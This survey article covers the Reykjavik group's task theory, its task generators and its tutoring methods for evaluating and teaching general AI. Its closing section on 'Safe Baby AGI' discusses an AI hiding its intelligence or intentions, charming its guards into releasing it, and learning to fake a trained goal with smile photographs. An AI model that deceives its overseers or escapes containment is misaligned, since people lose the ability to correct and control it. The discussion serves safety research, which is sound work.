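# Task theory, artificial pedagogy and the evaluation of general intelligence: the work of Jordi Bieger, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues in Reykjavik

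## The problem of testing general-purpose AI, 2014 to 2016

Task theory is a proposed general account of what properties tasks have, how they differ, and how to take them apart, combine them and vary them in a controlled way. In the mid-2010s a small group of AI researchers in Reykjavik began to argue that without such a theory, nobody could methodically test or teach a general-purpose AI system, meaning one that has to handle tasks its designers did not foresee. The group also proposed "artificial pedagogy", the study of how to teach artificial learners as distinct from how to build them. Both proposals grew out of a practical difficulty with testing.

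The two central figures are Kristinn R. Thórisson, a professor of computer science at Reykjavik University, and Jordi Bieger, who did doctoral research there on artificial pedagogy and the evaluation of general-purpose AI, according to TU Delft's *MSc. J.E. Bieger*. Thórisson co-founded CADIA, the university's AI laboratory, in 2005. He also directs the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM), a non-profit that, according to IIIM's *A Bridge between Academia and Industry*, started in 2009 with a large government grant and works closely with the university. The group presented much of its work at the conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has met since 2008. AGI Society's *The AGI Conference Series* (2026) describes the conference as the longest-running scientific gathering devoted entirely to general machine intelligence.

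### Basic concepts

Much of the work borrows from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step the program observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a reward. It tries to find the policy, or rule for choosing an action in each state, that earns the most reward in the long run. Researchers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states and actions, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state, and the reward for each such transition.

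The Reykjavik group uses the broader term task-environment for a task together with the environment in which it must be done. The environment contains objects and the rules by which they behave. The task specifies which states of the environment are desirable and which of them count as success or failure. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues also divide the agent into a controller and a body. The controller is the "mind", including everything that changes as the agent learns. The body is the set of sensors and actuators through which the controller reads and changes the world, and it counts as part of the task-environment. The same software therefore faces a different task-environment if the robot it steers has a blurred camera instead of a sharp one.

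### The case against single scores and fixed batteries

Most evaluation methods of the time produced one performance score on one task. In *Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems* (2015), Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues objected that such a score gives little insight and cannot be compared with a score on any other task. Suppose two programs both reach 80 points at a video game, but one needed an hour of practice and the other a month, and only one still plays well after learning a second game. The scores don't reflect these differences, which are the ones that matter most in a general learner. To detect them, the evaluator has to measure repeatedly, over time and across related tasks.

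In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) rejected an obvious remedy, a larger set of tasks that everyone agrees to use. They agreed that if the task and the environment vary between tests, nobody can attribute a difference in results to the systems. But a universal battery would have to suit every AI system and discriminate between every pair of them, which they considered impossible. It would also become obsolete and "fall victim to specialists on the test". Once developers know the tasks, they can build systems for them, and a high score is no longer evidence of how a system would perform on unforeseen tasks.

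This last argument is weaker against tests that stay secret or change every time. In *AI Evaluation*, a survey of the field, Hernández-Orallo (2014) pointed out that a generator can produce problems during the test. A developer then cannot prepare for particular problems, but can still specialise in the kind of problem that the generator makes. Hernández-Orallo, who worked in Valencia on a rival approach, shared the worry behind the argument, and remarked that the team behind the computer Deep Blue deserved the credit for defeating the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

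Tests modelled on people had other defects. In the Turing test, a machine passes if human judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Thórisson and colleagues complained that many such tests give only a yes-or-no answer on whether a system is truly intelligent, and that up to 2016 the answer had always been no. A developer whose system fails cannot tell whether it is closer to passing than last year's version. IQ tests give a graded score, but they define it by the distribution of results in a human population. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) also objected, in *Measuring universal intelligence*, that relatively simple specialised programs could cheat on IQ tests.

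### Merlin, 2014

The group's first tool addressed the narrow range of tasks used to test reinforcement learning. Researchers tried new algorithms on a few hand-made problems, such as balancing a pole, and success revealed little about how general an algorithm was. *Tunable and Generic Problem Instance Generation for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Garrett, Bieger and Thórisson, 2014) presented Merlin, a program that generates random Markov decision processes (MDPs) to the user's specifications. Earlier generators produced problems with a single reward signal, but Merlin can include several, as for a household robot that has to feed the pets, vacuum the floors and take out the garbage.

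The user chooses the number of states, actions and tasks. Merlin then generates a random graph in which each state is a point and each action is an arrow to another point. Every arrow has one reward per task. The user also sets how strongly the rewards of any two tasks correlate, and Merlin samples the rewards from a multivariate normal distribution with those correlations. In common types of random graph, any two points are only a few steps apart, so a learner finds the rewarding states too easily. Merlin therefore offers other shapes, such as a "random fern", which has a backbone with separate clusters branching off it. A wandering learner can stay trapped in these clusters for a long time.

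For problems with continuous quantities, such as speed or force, Merlin first builds a discrete problem, assigns numbers to its states and actions, and trains a statistical model, for instance a neural network, to fill in the values between them. Changing some of the network's weights produces a similar problem. A researcher can thus vary a problem in small steps and see at which step a learner's performance begins to change.

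Garrett and colleagues checked the output in two ways. They generated 50 problems with 500 states, eight actions and three tasks, specifying correlations of 0.7, −0.2 and −0.3 between the tasks, and measured average correlations of 0.703, −0.202 and −0.298. They then counted how many actions in each state were Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other action did better on one task and at least as well on all the others. With 20 actions and uncorrelated tasks, the average was 3.6 for two tasks, 14.2 for five and 19.7 for ten. Almost every action was therefore Pareto-optimal with ten tasks, so a learner would need another rule for choosing between them.

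The counts are close to those expected by chance. Among 20 actions with two independent random values each, the expected number that no other action dominates is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or 3.60. So the experiment confirms that Merlin generates problems as the user specifies, and it illustrates a difficulty for learners with many goals. Garrett and colleagues did not compare existing learning algorithms on such problems, leaving that for later work. They called the continuous side of Merlin "somewhat experimental" and had not yet added problems in which actions have uncertain results.

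The idea of a generator with adjustable properties also appeared in later work. *MDP Playground* (2019), for example, has settings for delayed rewards and noise, among others. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew still had a similar complaint in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where they found that work on learners with several objectives had focused narrowly on static environments.

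### Requirements for a test framework, 2015

A year after Merlin, the group judged that it did not adequately meet the needs of a general test framework. The 2015 paper by Thórisson and colleagues set out those needs as three requirements:

- Evaluators should be able to build task-environments easily, join them and take them apart, and scale or tune them with predictable effects.
- They should be able to generate task-environments automatically from a specification, including ones that grow as the system under test progresses.
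- They should be able to analyse a task-environment for features such as its complexity and its similarity to others.

The requirements serve different kinds of test. Near-identical variants let evaluators measure transfer, the use of what a system learned on one task to do or learn another. Scaling lets them track a system's growth, and automatic generation supplies tasks no system has seen.

The paper then names eleven properties that the framework should let an evaluator adjust. Among them, determinism is how consistently the same action has the same result. Ergodicity concerns whether an agent can get back to earlier states. For example, a driver can usually go back after a wrong turn, but a cook cannot restore a burnt sauce. Repeatability means that evaluators can rerun even a partly random environment exactly, just as organisers of duplicate bridge give every table the same shuffled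 hands.

Another four concern change over time and how finely the world is divided. Continuity is whether quantities vary smoothly or in steps, and how fine the steps are. In an asynchronous environment, actions and events have their own durations and may overlap, so the phone can ring while someone is stirring a pan, whereas players in a board game wait for each other. Dynamism is the extent to which things change without the agent doing anything, as they do in traffic but not in a crossword. Periodicity is repetition that a learner can exploit, such as the cycle of day and night or a street of identical houses.

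Observability and controllability describe the agent's access to the world. Fog reduces observability for a driver, and a heavy ship that responds slowly to the helm reduces controllability for its pilot. The remaining two properties are the number of agents, which may include rivals or a teacher, and the presence of multiple parallel causal chains. Cooking three dishes at once in a single oven involves such chains, since each dish cooks separately but a decision about one affects the others.

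Merlin clearly falls short of this list, although the paper does not itemise its limits. In Merlin's MDPs, one agent takes turns with its environment and sees the whole relevant state. A trained neural network that stands in for a continuous world is also hard to take apart.

Thórisson and colleagues proposed instead to describe a task-environment in a small language, as a set of variables and rules for how they affect one another. In their example, an agent starts at position (4, 10) on a plane and must reach (3, 3). It can change each coordinate by at most one per step, and it earns 10 points on arrival and loses 1 for every step before that. The best run takes seven steps and earns 4 points. Changing a line or two of the description alters a chosen property of the task. For example, the agent may see its own position one step late or see the goal only every other step, or the goal may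 move back and forth, following 4 + 3 sin(t), where t is time.

The example also shows that "predictable effects" is a demanding requirement. The paper introduces the moving goal only after making space continuous and letting the agent succeed by coming within a distance of one. In the original version, the agent moves in whole steps and must land exactly on the goal. The same edit there would make the task impossible, because after the start 4 + 3 sin(t) is never a whole number at a whole-numbered time. Thórisson and colleagues acknowledged that small changes in the code could have large effects, and suggested that tracing how someone had built a task from simpler ones would help. By then they had recreated tasks with logic about as complex as that of the games Pac-Man and Pong, but they had not finished the language or tested any AI systems with it.

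### Why, what and how to evaluate, 2016

*Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* turned from the tests to what people want to learn from them. Bieger and colleagues distinguished three purposes: finding out whether a system performs well enough on a particular task, finding its strengths and weaknesses, and establishing how far to trust it in untested situations. A designer looks for faults to repair, a teacher wants to know how training is going, and an adversary may look for weaknesses to exploit.

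They then named four qualities to measure. Performance should cover the time, energy and knowledge a system uses, as well as its accuracy. Adaptivity covers how fast a system learns, how much new knowledge it needs to do so, what it retains, and what it transfers. Robustness concerns when and how a system breaks down. They proposed to test the fourth quality, understanding, by whether a system can predict a phenomenon, explain it, achieve goals with it and recreate it.

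The measures of transfer are the most developed part. P(Y, A, K) is the performance of system A on task Y when it has knowledge K. To measure transfer from task X, the evaluator lets the system train on X, then records either P on Y with the knowledge gained or the time the system needs to reach a set level on Y. Suppose a learner needs ten hours to reach that level from scratch, but only five after training on X for four hours. The training-time transfer is five hours, and the total is nine hours, so training on X first saves an hour. If the training on X had taken six hours, the transfer would be the same, but the total would be eleven hours, and training on Y alone would be faster. Transfer can also be negative, and it can affect tasks learned earlier, as when a system learns a new task and loses an old one.

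To assess robustness, Bieger and colleagues suggested plotting performance against rising levels of noise, delay or distraction. A sudden drop to zero may mean that the system failed or that it sensibly shut itself down. They advised evaluators to construct or select tasks near the limits of a system's ability, where different systems are likely to behave differently, and to observe what a system does during the task as well as the final result. Evaluators also have to get the system to attempt the intended task, since it may do something else, just as a child left alone with a multiple-choice test may tick boxes to make a pretty pattern.

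The paper reports no experiments and acknowledges that most of its questions lack good answers. Its contribution is to break the question "how good is this system?" into separate quantities that researchers could measure if they had suitable tasks.

### The rival approach: averaging over generated environments

Another line of research kept the single score and tried to make it general. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defined an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of its performance over all computable environments:

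Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ an environment, V the total reward the agent can expect in it, and K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The simplest environments therefore get the most weight. No one can calculate this sum exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by sampling. Their test generates random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight commands, runs each as an environment, and averages the rewards an agent collects. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being generated, so simpler environments again get more weight.

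Over trials of 100,000 steps, the test ranked six agents in the expected order, from one that acted at random and scored zero to MC-AIXI, the most sophisticated. In shorter trials MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because it learned slowly. This result supports the Reykjavik group's complaint, because a score at one trial length does not show how fast an agent learns. It also shows that averaged scores can reveal this when they are taken at several trial lengths.

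Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a test that would adapt its difficulty to the subject and give an approximate score whenever it was stopped. They meant it for animals and people as well as machines, a range that the Reykjavik group never tried to cover.

The main weakness of the averaging approach is the choice of environments. Legg and Veness acknowledged that the results depend on the language that generates the environments, and could show only that they held up under one language and minor variations of it. Many of the BF programs of about 30 symbols that they inspected seemed incomprehensible. Thórisson and colleagues made the same point in 2015, writing that BF does not easily produce richly structured environments and that those it does produce are hard for people to analyse. They also faulted Hernández-Orallo's work for focusing on discrete and deterministic tasks. Legg and Veness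 report that in a related test, which used small random environments, people did no better than a simple learning algorithm. This gives the criticism some weight, because it suggests that such environments leave out much of what makes people capable.

The two sides agreed more about averaging than this exchange suggests. Hernández-Orallo warned that an average means little unless the scores share a scale, because a task worth up to 10,000 points will outweigh one worth a single point. In a later note, *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2018), he held that averaging over different tasks might make no sense without some account of their difficulty. He also adopted asynchronous time, one of the eleven properties of 2015. Bieger and colleagues used a weighted average in their general measure of learning efficiency, but required evaluators to normalise the scores and correct for the size and complexity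 of each task.

The two approaches differ in how much an evaluator must know about the tasks beforehand. Legg and Veness needed to know very little, and so had a working test that anyone could download, with an explicit rule for weighting environments and no reference to human abilities. But an evaluator could learn little from its score about why an agent failed or how it would do at a task somebody cares about. The Reykjavik approach was meant to diagnose such failures and to compare systems that had never taken the same test. But it gave no overall ranking, left the choice of properties to the designers' judgement, and by 2016 had no results on actual AI systems. It also depended on a measure of the distance between two tasks, for which Bieger and colleagues referred to a "yet-to-be-invented task theory".

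## The first formal theory of tasks, 2016

In 2016 the group published *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, an outline of the missing theory with definitions, one small example and a proposal for measuring tasks. Thórisson presented it at that year's AGI conference in New York, where he also co-organised a workshop on environments and evaluation (IIIM, 2016). FraMoTEC, a prototype program for building tasks, was based on an early draft of the theory.

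### The comparison with aircraft engineering

Thórisson and colleagues took aeronautics as their model. If an airline wants an aircraft that can carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic within eight hours, engineers can use physics to turn those figures into design requirements. They can then simulate the aircraft under different wind speeds, air pressures and runway lengths, and interpret the results because they know how each quantity affects it. AI researchers had nothing comparable and picked tasks case by case.

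The complaint about how researchers pick tasks still applied nine years later. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) observed that researchers in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network does the learning, often choose benchmarks by intuition and popularity.

Thórisson and colleagues wanted a theory that would let people do six things:

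- compare tasks, whether similar or dissimilar;
- describe a task or its parts more abstractly or more concretely;
- estimate the time, energy and other resources a task takes, and the cost of errors;
- characterise its complexity through quantities such as observability, the delay before feedback arrives, and the information the performer gets;
- divide it into subtasks, down to elementary actions;
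- construct new tasks by combining or varying old ones, or from a specification.

A teacher could then give a student system simplified parts of a task before the whole task, and a designer could estimate how much energy a robot's body needs before building it. Another version of the paper adds a use for the AI system itself, which has to decide which subtasks are feasible and worth the effort.

The most ambitious use of a task theory was in evaluation. An evaluator who knew how two tests relate to each other could compare a system that had taken one with a system that had taken the other. Each system could then be tested in its "natural habitat", without the universal test battery that the group considered impossible.

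Aeronautics covers the wing as well as the wind, so an engineer can calculate what a gust will do to a particular aircraft. Task theory, by contrast, leaves out the controller, because Thórisson and colleagues did not want to confuse properties of a learner with properties of its task. Suppose one robot can stack ten light boxes and another can stack three heavy ones. Even with an exact account of how the two jobs differ, an evaluator could not tell whether the first robot could do the second robot's job, since that also depends on what its controller has learned. The evaluator would know which task properties to vary, but would still have to measure how each system responds. Thórisson and colleagues accepted that a full evaluation would also need theories of learning, agents and teaching.

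### Definitions

The formal part of the theory starts with a world, which has five components:

W = ⟨V, F, S0, D, R⟩

V is the set of variables, meaning everything that can change or hold a value. F contains the dynamics, the "laws of nature" that turn the state at one moment into the state at the next: S(t+δ) = F(S(t)). S0 is the initial state. D gives the permitted values of each variable, and R contains relations between variables that hold in every state, such as the rule that a tank never holds more fuel than its capacity. An environment is a part of the world that contains some of its variables and the rules that concern them.

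A state gives every variable a value. A partial state covers only some of the variables and can give each a range instead of an exact value. For example, "the car is between 10 and 12 metres from the wall" is a partial state that leaves the car's speed and fuel unspecified. Real goals are usually partial states, because they concern only a few variables and no sensor is exact.

The body is a pair of lists, B = ⟨V_S, V_A⟩. The controller can read the variables in V_S and set those in V_A.

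A problem consists of an initial state, goal states to reach and failure states to avoid. Problems can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". A solution is a sequence of actions that leads through all the goal states and none of the failure states. A task is a problem assigned to an agent, together with the way the agent learns of it. Two robots that must reach an exit have the same problem but different tasks if one has a floor plan and the other only gets a reward at the exit.

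AI researchers commonly distinguish achievement goals, such as getting a room to 20 degrees, from maintenance goals, such as keeping it there until evening. Thórisson and colleagues treated both as one kind of goal with different durations. A physical state has to last for some time before anyone can detect it, so even an achievement goal requires the agent to hold a state briefly. A maintenance goal requires holding it for longer, relative to the length of the task. Every goal therefore needs a duration as well as a target value and a margin of error.

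Under these definitions, a task can only be a success, a failure or "in progress", but an evaluator can express degrees of success by assigning several tasks at once. For example, an agent that should finish within two seconds, and preferably within one, gets a separate task for each deadline.

### A driving task, worked through

The paper's example is a car on a frictionless surface. The car has a mass of 2 kg and 10 J of fuel, and starts at rest at 2 m. Its controller can read the position and set the engine's power anywhere from 0 to 10 J per second. The goal is a partial state with three conditions: the position is beyond 10 m, the time is under 5 seconds, and some fuel remains.

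With this mass, a car that has run at constant power P for t seconds has a speed of √(Pt) and has covered ⅔ · √P · t^(3/2) metres. At full power the fuel lasts one second, in which the car covers 2.11 m and reaches 3.16 m/s. It then coasts the remaining 5.89 m in 1.863 seconds. Thórisson and colleagues gave the total of 2.863 seconds as the fastest solution. They also gave a solution that uses less fuel, with a constant power of 0.15, which takes 9.865 seconds and leaves 8.52 J.

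Neither run is a solution by the paper's definition. The full-power run leaves no fuel, although the goal requires some to remain, and the fuel-saving run takes almost twice the permitted time. The full-power run is easy to fix, since a driver who cuts the engine after 0.99 seconds still arrives in 2.87 seconds with 0.1 J left. The equations also allow the fuel to fall below zero, and a car that kept accelerating on negative fuel would arrive after 2.43 seconds. The figure of 2.863 seconds assumes that the engine stops when the tank is empty, a rule that should be part of the description of the world.

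The task does have solutions. The last two rows of this table describe a car that arrives just before the deadline. They follow from the paper's equations but do not appear in the paper.

| Way of driving | Arrival (s) | Fuel used (J) | Meets the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full power until the fuel runs out | 2.863 | 10 | No, no fuel left |
| Constant power of 0.15 | 9.865 | 1.48 | No, too late |
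| Constant power of about 1.15 | just under 5 | 5.76 | Yes |
| Full power for about 0.265 s, then coasting | just under 5 | 2.65 | Yes |

The coasting driver needs less than half as much fuel as the driver who holds the power constant. Without friction, all the fuel turns into speed and none of the speed is lost, so it is best to gain speed as early as possible. The driver therefore uses the least fuel to arrive by any given time by applying full power first and then coasting. This takes at least 8.72 J to arrive in 3 seconds, 4.30 J in 4 seconds, 2.65 J in 5 seconds and 0.64 J in 10 seconds.

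These pairs form a time–energy trade-off curve. No driver can get below it, and a run's height above it is the energy the driver wasted. The constant-power run wastes about 3.1 J. Even the run that the paper offers as an example of optimising energy use lies above the curve, because a coasting car could arrive at the same time using 0.66 J. An evaluator can thus judge a controller against the limits of the task, without a human score or a rival system. The curve also shows why Thórisson and colleagues insisted that every realistic task have a deadline. Without one, this car could always use less energy by arriving later, so there would be no best solution.

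### Measuring a task by the share of solutions

The trade-off curve applies to an ideal driver, but a real controller will not find the best actions at once. To measure how easily an agent can fail, Thórisson and colleagues proposed calculating the share of all possible action sequences that solve the task, which is the probability that an agent acting at random will succeed. They hoped that calculating this share under various limits on time and energy would give every task a position in a many-dimensional space, where the distance between two tasks would be a physical measurement.

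The number of sequences grows very quickly. A driver who chooses among three power settings every quarter of a second for five seconds has 3^20 possible sequences, or nearly 3.5 billion. Thórisson and colleagues acknowledged that listing every sequence is feasible only for very small tasks. They suggested building larger tasks from small ones whose shares are known, and stated that the shares multiply when an agent does the tasks in series.

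This is correct if the tasks are independent. For example, suppose a delivery robot has to collect a parcel and then deliver it. If one in ten of its possible routes reaches the parcel and one in five reaches the customer, a robot that picks both routes at random succeeds with probability 1/10 × 1/5, or 1/50.

The rule can fail when the stages share a fuel budget. Suppose each stage has ten routes. The only good route to the parcel takes 6 units of fuel, and the two good routes to the customer take 3 and 5. With 11 units for the whole trip, 2 of the 100 combinations work, which is again 1/50. With 10 units only one combination works, and with 8 units none does, although the robot could complete either stage on that budget. Since Thórisson and colleagues wanted every task to have limits on energy and time, tasks that share a budget are the normal case in their theory, and multiplication will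 often give the wrong answer. How one stage ends can also affect how the next one starts, for example if the robot arrives at the parcel too fast to stop.

The share also depends on what counts as acting at random. In the driving task, a driver who picks one power setting between 0 and 10 and keeps it succeeds if the setting is between about 1.15 and 2.64, which gives a share of roughly 15%. In the same task, a driver who picks a new setting every hundredth of a second averages close to half power, runs out of fuel after about two seconds, roughly halfway to the target, and almost never succeeds. A precise description of the body could fix how often the controller may act, but the share would then depend partly on that choice.

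Abel, Allen and colleagues (2021) later studied a similar measure in more depth in *Bad-Policy Density*, counting policies instead of action sequences. For a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, their measure is the fraction of deterministic policies whose expected reward from the starting state does not exceed a chosen threshold. They proved that how much experience a simple learner needs, if it tries policies at random and discards the bad ones, depends on this fraction and not on the number of states or actions. The share of solutions therefore affects how hard learning is, at least for this kind of learner.

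They also proved that calculating the fraction is NP-hard, so no known method can calculate it efficiently in all cases. Sampling policies gives an estimate within a fixed margin, but this helps little when nearly all policies are bad. If one policy in a million succeeds, an estimate of "less than one in a thousand" is accurate but uninformative. Abel and colleagues noted another weakness, that rewards for partial progress can make a task much easier to learn without changing the fraction.

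Measures based on random behaviour can rank tasks in the wrong order. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tested two such measures on simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. The first, policy information capacity, measures how strongly a policy's settings determine its reward, and the second measures how strongly they determine whether the policy acts optimally. They ran 10,000 neural networks with random weights on each of six tasks. When the arms received a reward for getting closer to the target, policy information capacity ranked an arm with two links as easier than arms with one, although a standard learning algorithm took longest to master the two-link arm. When the only reward came at the target, the second measure ranked the two-link task as easier, although the same algorithm could not solve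 it without an added technique. Both measures differ from the 2016 share, but none of the three takes account of how an agent improves with practice.

Nkhumise and colleagues could detect the errors because they had built a family of closely related tasks whose order of difficulty they knew. They recommended testing new measures on such families before applying them to large, mixed benchmarks. Their work supports the Reykjavik group's case for controlled variants of tasks, but counts against using random behaviour to measure tasks.

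The share of solutions also leaves out perception. If fog blurs the position sensor in the driving task, the same sequences of power settings still reach the target, so the share does not change, but the task becomes harder for a controller. Conserva and colleagues found that the way an environment is represented to the agent dominates its difficulty in deep reinforcement learning, and that measures that leave this out predict performance poorly. The 2016 definitions can still describe such differences, because they count sensors as part of the task-environment.

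### FraMoTEC

While the task theory paper was still under review, *FraMoTEC*, by Thröstur Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, described a Python framework for building and simulating tasks of this kind. The framework (short for Framework for Modular Task-Environment Construction) was the subject of Thorarensen's master's thesis.

A designer assembles a task from a few types of component. Objects have a value, such as a car's position, and physical properties such as velocity, mass and friction. Motors let the controller use energy to move objects, and sensors report their values, with noise if the designer wants it. Transitions add rules, for instance that a car gets lighter as it burns fuel. A designer can package components as a system and reuse it, so one kind of car can replace another while the rest of the task stays the same. Starting values and goals can be ranges, from which the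 program generates many slightly different tasks. FraMoTEC also draws the time–energy curve for a task and plots a controller's runs against it, with later runs in darker colours to show any improvement.

Goals in FraMoTEC have a target value, a tolerance and time limits, and one goal can be a precondition for another. A goal counts as met from the first moment its condition holds, even if the condition later fails, unless something resets it. Thorarensen and colleagues suggested turning a race into a parking task by making zero speed a precondition for reaching the parking space. But a car that starts at rest meets the speed goal immediately, so it can pass the test by driving through the space at full speed. The designer needs a single goal that requires the right place and zero speed at the same moment, which a partial state in the 2016 theory can express.

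The first experiments used SARSA, a simple reinforcement learning method that estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step. Every quarter of a second the learner chose full power forwards, full power backwards or none. The researchers had removed the half-power settings of an earlier version because they hampered the learner. The closer the objects were to their goals, the higher the reward. The learner first practised from starting positions near the goal, then from positions gradually further away. It then had 200 attempts at the full task and kept learning throughout them.

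The learner faced two tasks. In a one-dimensional race, it had to bring an object to within 5 units of a target in 60 seconds, using a 200-watt motor and at most 5,000 J of energy, which lasts only 25 seconds at full power. In the "locking plotter" task, it had to reach the target and then switch on a plotter, which locks the object in place while it is on. A learner that switches the plotter on too early cannot move the object until it switches the plotter off.

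The researchers presented the results as plots of time and energy, not as success rates. They described the plotter task as harder because it had an extra object, rule and goal. However, it also had twice the energy budget, so a difference between the two sets of results would not show the effect of the plotter alone. Separating such effects was a main reason for having a task theory.

Thorarensen and colleagues then gave the plotter task to a hand-coded controller, which drove at full power towards the target and switched on the plotter when it was close enough. It did much better than the SARSA learner and was more consistent, but it did not improve over the 200 attempts. They pointed out that they had tailored it to win.

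The last experiment tested how a task scales. The controller had to move 10 or 20 values from about 3 to about 10, but could power only one at a time. It followed a hand-written rule and always chose the value furthest from its goal. Over 100 runs of each version, the 20-dimensional task took more time and energy than the 10-dimensional one, but less than twice as much. Thorarensen and colleagues concluded that the controller seemed to scale well, but added that the result might partly reflect how well they had constructed the environment. One possible reason the time and energy did not double is that objects in FraMoTEC keep moving after a push, so several can approach their goals at once. The controller does not learn, so the experiment did not test how learning scales.

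Thorarensen went further in *task-env-model*, the code repository for the thesis, writing that FraMoTEC can be used to evaluate "both simple and complex state of the art controllers". The paper's experiments used one basic learner and two short hand-written rules, so they do not test the claim about complex controllers.

Thorarensen and colleagues called the framework's analysis "very limited" and its automatic generation of tasks rudimentary. Each object could move in only one dimension by default, and the framework did not explicitly support rewards. Of the eleven properties on the 2015 list, periodicity and asynchronous action still required users to write their own code, as did most interactions between agents. The largest gap was in the theory. They could not yet predict how adding a dimension or goal would change the minimum time and energy a task required, so they could not scale a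 task with predictable effects, as the group had required in 2015. *Towards a theory of causally grounded tasks*, a later Reykjavik master's thesis, sought a better basis for such analysis in the causal relationships within a task.

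## Teaching learning systems and checking what they understand, 2014 to 2018

Task theory deliberately left out the learner, which the Reykjavik group studied in a parallel line of work on teaching. That work began two years before the first formal theory of tasks. It gave the group one of its main reasons for wanting such a theory, because a teacher who wants to start with an easier version of a task has to know what makes it easier.

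### Tutoring methods, 2014

People and other animals need parents, teachers and peers to become intelligent. In *Raising AI* (2014), Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett objected to AI developers releasing a learner directly into its final task without similar help. They distinguished a system's potential intelligence, the most it could reach in its lifetime, from its realised intelligence at a given moment. A baby has high potential intelligence but little realised intelligence. The researchers expected a well-raised system to realise more of its potential, and to do so sooner, but did not specify how to measure potential or realised intelligence.

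They then described nine methods of tutoring, by which they meant helping a learner with a new task:

| Method | What the tutor does | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic rewarding | Gives extra feedback along the way, such as points for capturing a chess piece | The ability to learn from rewards |
| Decomposition | Trains the parts of a task separately | A memory that keeps old parts while it learns new ones |
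| Simplification | Starts with an easy version and gradually makes it harder | The ability to generalise from easy versions to hard ones |
| Situation selection | Picks the situations to practise, often those the learner gets wrong | Little beyond the ability to practise, since the tutor finds the weak spots |
| Teleoperation | Takes over the learner's actions, as a tennis coach moves a pupil's arm | The ability to learn from actions it did not choose |
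| Demonstration | Performs the task in view of the learner | The ability to recognise the tutor's actions and map them onto its own |
| Coaching | Tells the learner what to do at each moment | A shared language, and a link from instructions to actions |
| Explanation | Describes in advance what to do, or draws an analogy | Language, a good memory and relevant prior knowledge |
| Cooperation | Does the task together with the learner | The same as for simplification and demonstration, which it combines |

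Decomposition and simplification both produce easier tasks, but practising a simplified task prepares a learner better for the whole task than practising a single part of it. Someone who has practised driving in an empty car park can manage a quiet road fairly well, unlike someone who has practised only changing gear.

Bieger and colleagues tried seven of the methods, all except explanation and cooperation, on a program that used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action much as SARSA did in the FraMoTEC experiments. The program had to find a goal on a 15-by-15 grid, solve a 3-by-2 sliding puzzle, or solve the puzzle and a 5-by-5 grid one after the other. The researchers counted the training steps it needed to reach optimal behaviour. Each method they plotted reduced this number significantly on at least one task. However, they plotted only the positive results, on a logarithmic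 chart without exact figures, so the results don't show how often each method helps. They stressed that this was an illustration, not an experimental study, and added that a naive approach sometimes works better.

The program's settings explain why extra rewards helped. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, but every step of delay multiplied the value of a future reward by 0.75. For a learner in the opposite corner of the large grid, 28 moves from the goal, the right first move was therefore worth only about 0.04 points. The tutor's 1-point penalty for a bad move was immediate, so it was not discounted. Extra rewards can also mislead a learner. For example, a chess player who earns points for captures may delay a certain win to take more pieces.

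Decomposition has a related problem. Suppose the program practises the puzzle separately and earns 100 for solving it, so it learns that the last move is worth 100. In the combined task, that move only gives access to the grid, and if the goal is eight moves further on, the move is worth about 10. The program then has to correct its estimates for the whole puzzle.

Tutoring also takes the tutor's time. A program in a simulated world can take thousands of steps per second, so a human tutor who halves the number of steps it needs may still make training slower. Bieger and colleagues suggested using specialised AI programs as tutors instead.

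Most of the nine methods had precedents in machine learning, which the paper cites. Developers now commonly train large language models on examples of good answers and then with rewards. These two steps correspond roughly to coaching and rewarding in the 2014 paper, but both have older roots in supervised and reinforcement learning.

### Safety through upbringing, 2015

The group soon used the idea of upbringing to address the fear that an artificial general intelligence could destroy humanity. Some researchers had proposed slowing or stopping work on such systems until theorists could guarantee their safety. Bieger and Thórisson replied in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), written with Pei Wang of Temple University, who developed NARS, a reasoning system meant to learn with limited knowledge and resources. The paper argues that no such guarantee is possible, because a general system keeps learning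 in surroundings that nobody can fully predict, so its behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design.

Bieger and colleagues argued that any practical AGI would begin with very little knowledge, like a baby, and that its developers could decide what to teach it. The developers could also monitor whether it was acquiring computing power or learning about warfare, and let it develop only as far as they felt comfortable.

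Critics of such controls had pointed out that a very intelligent system could charm its guards into releasing it, or hide how intelligent it was. Bieger and colleagues answered that a baby-level system could do neither, and that even under the most extreme forecasts a system would not become dangerous in a single step. They also doubted that a more advanced system would attack people, because it would have limited time to think and many goals to pursue, might regard people as partners, and would know that a failed attack could lead to its destruction.

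The weakest step in the argument is the inference from early behaviour to later behaviour. Parents cannot tell from a two-year-old who cannot yet lie convincingly whether the child will lie at twenty. At some stage a growing system becomes able to hide its intentions, and its good behaviour is then no longer reliable evidence of them. Gradual growth helps only if its teachers notice that stage in time. Bieger and colleagues also held that nobody could predict the longer-term behaviour of such a system even with its full source code. If so, a record of good upbringing does not allow a reliable prediction either.

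Teachers may also teach something other than what they intended. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* gives the example of training an AGI to promote outcomes associated with camera images of smiling people. The system might learn to make people happy or to put photographs of smiles in front of the camera, and both would look like success during training.

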